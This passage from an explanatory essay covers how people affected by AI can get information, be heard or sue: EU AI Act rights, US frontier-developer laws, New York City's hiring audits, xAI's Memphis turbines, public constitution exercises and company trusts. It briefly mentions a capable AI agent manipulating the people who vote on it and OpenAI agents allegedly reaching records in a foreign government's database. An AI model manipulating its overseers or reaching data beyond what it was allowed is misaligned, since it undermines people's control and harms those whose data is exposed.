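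| 85, complaint | A complaint the regulator must take into account | Anyone, including organisations | Only if the regulator acts | 2 August 2026 |
| 86, explanation | The software's role and the main elements of the decision | People whom such a decision significantly affects | No | 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |

Ana would have to seek an order against the company elsewhere, most likely from a court applying discrimination law. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) criticises the Act for giving individuals no redress. The drafters assumed this was unnecessary, since *Recital 170* of the Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That is reasonable where a person can prove discrimination, but less convincing where the software simply made a mistake about them.

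A pedestrian has weaker rights than Ana. Nobody makes a decision about the pedestrian that a company could explain, so of these four articles, only the one that gives a right to complain helps her. The Act also leaves cars mostly to other laws.

### Rights that arrive late

All four articles were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers Articles 26 and 27 but not 85 and 86.

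Ana currently has a right under Article 86 to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Ana could answer that lawmakers deliberately left Article 86 unchanged. No court has settled the point. Even if she is right, nobody has to tell her that software ranked her, so she may not know to ask for an explanation.

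An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same product for years, and Ana's employer could use it without ever telling applicants. Frequent updates may eventually bring much of this software under the Act, but vendors now have a reason to call each update minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

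The amendments also gave one group of third parties stronger protection than notice. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or a foreseeable result that the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Unlike a right to information, the ban protects people who never hear about the system. The women whose photographs were edited with Grok to make them appear undressed could not ask for an explanation of a decision, but they can now complain of a breach. Because Grok is built into X, a very large platform, the AI Office can investigate xAI and fine it.

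### What American states require of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

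These laws concern disasters more than everyday harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ana's rejection and the death of one pedestrian both fall far below that threshold.

Outsiders can do very little about what developers disclose. Anyone can read a developer's published framework, though the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. California must also let members of the public report critical incidents, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary. If a developer breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Employees have more rights than outsiders,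 because California protects those who report dangers and lets them go to court if their employer retaliates.

Publishing a framework can still help outsiders indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to test for a danger and then skips the test, an injured person's lawyer can cite that promise as the standard the developer should have met. Journalists and rival companies can also compare frameworks. But this help depends on someone with more resources than the exposed person taking an interest.

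### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no pass mark, so they can keep using a tool with bad results. They must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but employers do not have to offer one.

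For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. An earlier search by Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results.

These figures do not show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Some use no such tool, and others have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. The researchers called the absence of an audit "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether it is lawful. An applicant who finds no audit therefore has no basis for a complaint.

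The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Those cases are unconfirmed, but the gap suggests that the city was not checking thoroughly. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its helpline about hiring tools never reached the right department. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city has since agreed to most of their recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

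The EU's plan has the same weakness. Both laws let the company make the initial decision about whether its own software is covered, then rely on complaints from people who may not know the software exists. An employer that cared only about money would also often stay silent, because a first violation in New York costs up to $500, while a published audit showing that a tool favours men could help a rejected woman bring a much larger discrimination claim.

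### Who gets to look inside

Outsiders could check these systems if they had access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that academics, journalists and campaigners exposed many of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, but that lawmakers mostly favour audits that companies commission, pay for and control. Such audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers. A firm that sells software to police forces, for example, will consider what the police want before what the people they stop and search want.

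Official testers can also miss problems. For years, the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups. It started measuring them only after an outside project, *Gender Shades*, found large ones. NIST then reported that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, health care, food safety and other fields. In all of them, auditors had some way to get confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or inspect the accounts. Outsiders who study AI usually have no such right, and a law that grants access may limit it to a few people. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, gives vetted researchers access to data from large platforms, but people harmed by a platform cannot use that provision.

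The comparison suggests that how well audits work in Illinois from 2028 will depend largely on who picks and pays the auditor, how much the auditor can see and how much the public can read afterwards. An auditor who wants the developer to rehire them has a reason to be lenient. Even a strict auditor will answer the questions the law requires, which may not be the ones a nurse in Nairobi or a neighbour of a data centre would ask.

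### Gas turbines in Memphis

People who live near an AI company's buildings can use older and stronger laws. In the summer of 2024, xAI began running gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. xAI had no air permit for the turbines and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which the county health department accepted. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial pictures showing 35 turbines on the site.

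Waiting for grid power would have delayed xAI by months in a race with other developers. Using the turbines instead gave the company more computing but exposed its neighbours to the exhaust.

The neighbours did get a hearing. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and in April hundreds of residents, most of them angry, came to a public meeting. On 2 July, when turbines had already been running for about a year, the health department approved all 15. The permit set emission limits and required pollution controls.

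The threat of a lawsuit offered more leverage. The federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. The civil rights organisation NAACP gave xAI notice in June 2025, and the company removed the turbines that its permit did not cover. The threat probably helped, but xAI had also begun to receive grid power and had said it would remove some turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency clarified that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable.

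So the neighbours got fewer turbines, controls on those that remained, and limits that a court could enforce. They could not refuse the project, and nobody compensated them for the year before the permit. If they had sued and won, any fines would have gone mainly to the government. Meanwhile, xAI set up more turbines a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials again treated them as temporary, and the NAACP had to give notice a second time.

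Still, these residents had the right to go to court themselves when the regulator did nothing, which neither Ana nor the public in California has. They could use it because pollution law had existed for half a century and anyone can photograph a turbine from the air. People put at risk by an unsafe model on a server have no such visible evidence to collect.

### The Aarhus model

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty which most European countries have joined, combines these rights for environmental decisions. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority should normally answer within a month. When an authority considers a project such as a large power station, it must let the public take part early, "when all options are open", and take account of what they say. People can then ask a court to review whether the authority followed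 the law. Environmental organisations can also bring cases, so residents do not have to go to court alone.

The United States has not joined the Aarhus Convention. The main effect of a rule like the convention's in Memphis would have been to let residents speak before the first turbine ran. It would not have given them a veto, because an authority can listen properly and still approve the project.

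The three rights depend on each other. New York's hiring law gives people information but no practical way to act on it, and officials can ignore what people say at a hearing if no one can take them to court afterwards. A right to sue is also of little use if losing could cost someone their house. The treaty therefore requires that going to court not be "prohibitively expensive". After the committee that monitors the treaty criticised Britain over this, England and Wales introduced a cap, normally £5,000, on what an individual who loses an environmental case has to pay the other side.

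The convention would cover an AI company's power station but not the release of its model. A similar law for AI could let people request safety test results, comment before a release and challenge a regulator that ignored its own rules. But a public body would first have to make a decision that people could challenge. In Memphis the health department had to grant a permit, whereas an American developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission.

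### Delay, capture and secrecy

Delays from hearings and lawsuits can also hurt people. If a robotaxi service would prevent 40 pedestrian injuries a year in a city, a six-month hearing would lead to 20 more injuries. That is a good reason to set short, fixed deadlines and to let a service start on a small scale while people comment. It is a weaker reason to skip the hearing, because mistakes that nobody catches beforehand also injure people. The process doesn't always slow the company down, either. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis throughout the six months or so that its permit took.

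Organised groups may also take over a process meant for everyone. Homeowners with free evenings often dominate American planning meetings and block housing that would benefit people who do not live there yet. Rival companies, or professionals protecting their jobs, could dominate an AI hearing in the same way. But Boxtown's residents needed an organised group, since few of them could have hired a plane or a Clean Air Act lawyer. Companies are always organised, so keeping campaigners out would leave the regulator hearing from only one side. Officials can ask speakers who pays them and seek out people who did not come.

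Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for turbines, because a full report on how someone got past a model's safeguards can help others do the same, like the details of an unfixed software flaw. Regulators could let an inspector see the method while telling the public at once that the safeguard failed, how often and who was exposed. The public would get the rest after the repair. Similarly, the Aarhus Convention lets authorities withhold trade secrets, but not information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment.

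Security concerns don't justify Ana's employer telling her nothing. The company has a reason to keep the exact scoring formula private, because some applicants would stuff their CVs with the right words if they knew it. But telling Ana that software ranked her, and that it marked her down for two years away from work, would hardly help anyone cheat.

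## Do public panels and company trusts give outsiders real influence?

Boxtown's residents got a hearing because xAI needed a permit. No American law requires a developer to consult the public before it releases a model, but several developers have asked people what their models should do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given some control over themselves to bodies with a duty to serve humanity as well as shareholders.

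### A ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight ways American officials involved poor people in decisions about their neighbourhoods. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to correct them. In one example of therapy, a Pennsylvania man complained to a local agency that a hospital doctor had sent his sick baby home and the baby had died, and the agency invited him to childcare classes.

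Arnstein calls the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but officials still decide. On the sixth rung, partnership, citizens can negotiate with officials. On the top two, delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme.

Surveys are a form of consultation, and the choice of questions limits what people can ask for. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women did not know what else was possible, and Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was an option.

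### Who gets a seat

The organiser of a public panel can choose participants by lottery, invite them or let anyone come. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but it will usually miss a small group that bears most of a risk. If 3,000 adults live beside a data centre, a random sample of 1,000 American adults has about a 1 in 90 chance of including any of them. People who cannot take time off work may also turn down a place.

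An open call suits those neighbours better, because people with a lot at stake have a reason to turn up, as hundreds did in Memphis. But they have to know about the risk first, and organised groups whose members have free evenings will come too. An organiser who invites people can seek out those who are exposed, or avoid anyone likely to cause trouble. Arnstein describes officials who put a few "worthy" poor people on a board where the other members could easily outvote them.

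Choosing panel members by lot from the people exposed to a risk would avoid some of these problems, provided the organiser can identify those people. An organiser can easily find the neighbours of a data centre, but it is almost impossible to identify the future victims of a cyberattack.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training an AI model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They could not balance the sample by race because the survey firm did not track it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, after trial runs without this filter had produced poor data, but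 those people can still be harmed when others use it.

Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 percent of each group agreed, it scored 0.81 and passed the cut-off of about 0.72. If 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agreed, it scored 0.57 and failed.

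*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one only if the smaller group votes differently often enough for the software to detect it. Suppose 2 percent of each group are blind, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.96 and pass easily. In this case the majority did consider people with disabilities. The public constitution asked for a model that was accessible to them, which Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically mention.

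Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested. The models scored almost the same on language (72.3 percent against 72.4) and mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness. No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

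Anthropic had not promised to adopt the result. It later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

The format also restricted what participants could ask for. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to do that. They were right about the technology, but reporting probably matters more to the families in Tumbler Ridge than most of the issues that remained. Participants could influence how a chatbot answers, but not when the company calls the police or whether it releases a model.

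### OpenAI, Meta and the Global Dialogues

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and stated in advance that the results would not bind it. For its own later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. All had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time.

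Researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules. Outsiders depend most on these rules because users cannot override them.

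Rejecting a popular change can protect outsiders. Participants judged one conversation at a time, while the reviewers also considered whether looser rules might allow mass manipulation. When a user asks a chatbot for political propaganda, for example, the voters who receive it are third parties. But OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give the danger to those voters, so the study was still a consultation.

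Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a poll, discussed the issues in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the poll again. Unlike a quick survey, this gave people time to think and showed their views once they knew more about the subject. Meta published the results but did not commit to following them.

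The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a regular survey in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries give their views on AI. The survey reaches people who live far from any major developer, but the organisers cannot make a company act on the answers.

A panel's advice can carry weight without being binding if someone has promised to respond to it. When Ireland set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, parliament resolved that the government would respond to each of its recommendations, so politicians could reject one but would have to do so publicly. In 2017 the assembly's 99 randomly chosen members recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the necessary constitutional change a year later.

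Some laws require consent. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, cite an Indian law that requires 80 percent of affected families to agree before the state can take land for a private company's project. Those families can collectively refuse, a power that none of the AI exercises offered.

### Participation as public relations

In *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), 12 people, nine of them working at AI companies, described how the industry involves the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that the people companies consulted got no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. One employee recalled an order to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies mostly consulted outside experts rather than ordinary people. Staff called the work expensive, and often nobody in the company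 was clearly responsible for it.

Several interviewees worried about "participation washing", in which a company uses a consultation to look responsible without giving anything up. This can leave outsiders worse off than having no consultation if a regulator concludes that the public has already had its say.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they took place in late 2022 and early 2023, before the exercises described above. But most of the interviewees had volunteered because they already knew about public participation, so if they could describe few real examples, there were probably not many.

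Defenders of panels reply that people exposed to a risk can improve a decision without controlling it, because they know things that experts do not. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed lessons in spending wisely. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare checks. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services.

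Barnett and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge about AI in the news media. Lay people read short stories about possible harms and suggested who should do what to prevent them. A second group then ranked the 228 distinct proposals. The researchers had chosen the ten harms beforehand, so the study is stronger evidence for asking the public for remedies than for the claim that panels find harms experts have missed.

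Companies also have a commercial reason to learn from some people and not others. One employee Groves and colleagues interviewed said that engaging with people should lead to better products and higher profits. That is true of customers, but a robotaxi company earns nothing extra by finding out what worries pedestrians.

### A proposal for binding control

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting affected people decide whether an AI agent runs. Suppose a town uses an agent to manage its electricity grid. In each period, residents can spend credits on authorising the agent or halting it. To score each side, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If support reaches a minimum and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent gets a licence for a limited amount of computing. The chips that run the agent enforce this licence,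 so the agent stops when it has used that amount. A separate safety limit caps the amount, and no vote can raise that limit.

The square roots make the number of people count for more than their wealth. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 credits each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters score (5 × √4)², or 100, and the objector scores 36, so the agent runs even though the objector spent more than all the supporters together.

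This rule stops a rich person from buying the decision, but it can also cause a small group that bears most of the risk to lose. Suppose 1,000 residents who would save a little on their bills spend 1 credit each. Another 20, who rely on medical equipment at home and fear power cuts, spend 100 each. The 20 have spent twice as much in total, yet they lose by 40,000 to 1,000,000.

The deployer would also post a bond and forfeit it to injured people if an audit or a court-like process confirmed the harm. Only people who had spent credits on halting the agent could collect, so someone who never heard about the risk would get nothing. In return, the deployer's liability would be capped at the bond if it kept to the licence.

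Chandra and colleagues restrict their proposal to agents that affect a definable community and whose harm is reversible, which rules out weapons and general-purpose chatbots. The proposal also requires someone everyone trusts to judge whether harm occurred. They do not expect companies to volunteer, so a regulator would have to impose the system unless the users owned the agent. The main problem they leave unsolved is that a capable agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

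### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors can weigh a public mission and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' profits, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors, and its five trustees have no financial interest in the company.

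In early October 2026, Anthropic's trust could fill four of the seven seats on the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the four was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's three directors could not outvote the other three. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trust still elects a majority of the board, but a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

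The trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. The most recent is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Unlike the public panels, the trust has real power, but people exposed to Anthropic's models have no part in choosing the trustees. The trustees also act as proxies for people who cannot correct them, as do those who speak for future generations.

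The trust cannot directly block a model's release. It can appoint directors who would block it and remove directors who refuse to, but the model could be released before the directors acted.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule or change the trust on terms the company has not published. The company's charter does not let shareholders convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, loops found, but the trust agreement is not public and may give them another way to weaken the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

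Outsiders cannot sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people its mission is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue to make directors consider the mission, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares. A well-funded campaign group could afford that, but judges usually defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

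### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares in the business and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time all but one of them also sat on the board of the business.

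Outsiders have a somewhat better chance of seeing the Foundation's duties enforced, because it is a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the reorganisation only after OpenAI made several commitments. One was that directors of the business would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

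If OpenAI broke that commitment, the attorneys general could sue, and California's has shown a willingness to sue the company over the attack on Hugging Face. A person exposed to one of OpenAI's models generally could not sue over the breach and would have to persuade an attorney general to do so. Unlike Californians, a patient whose records OpenAI's agents allegedly reached in a foreign government's database also cannot vote California's attorney general out of office.
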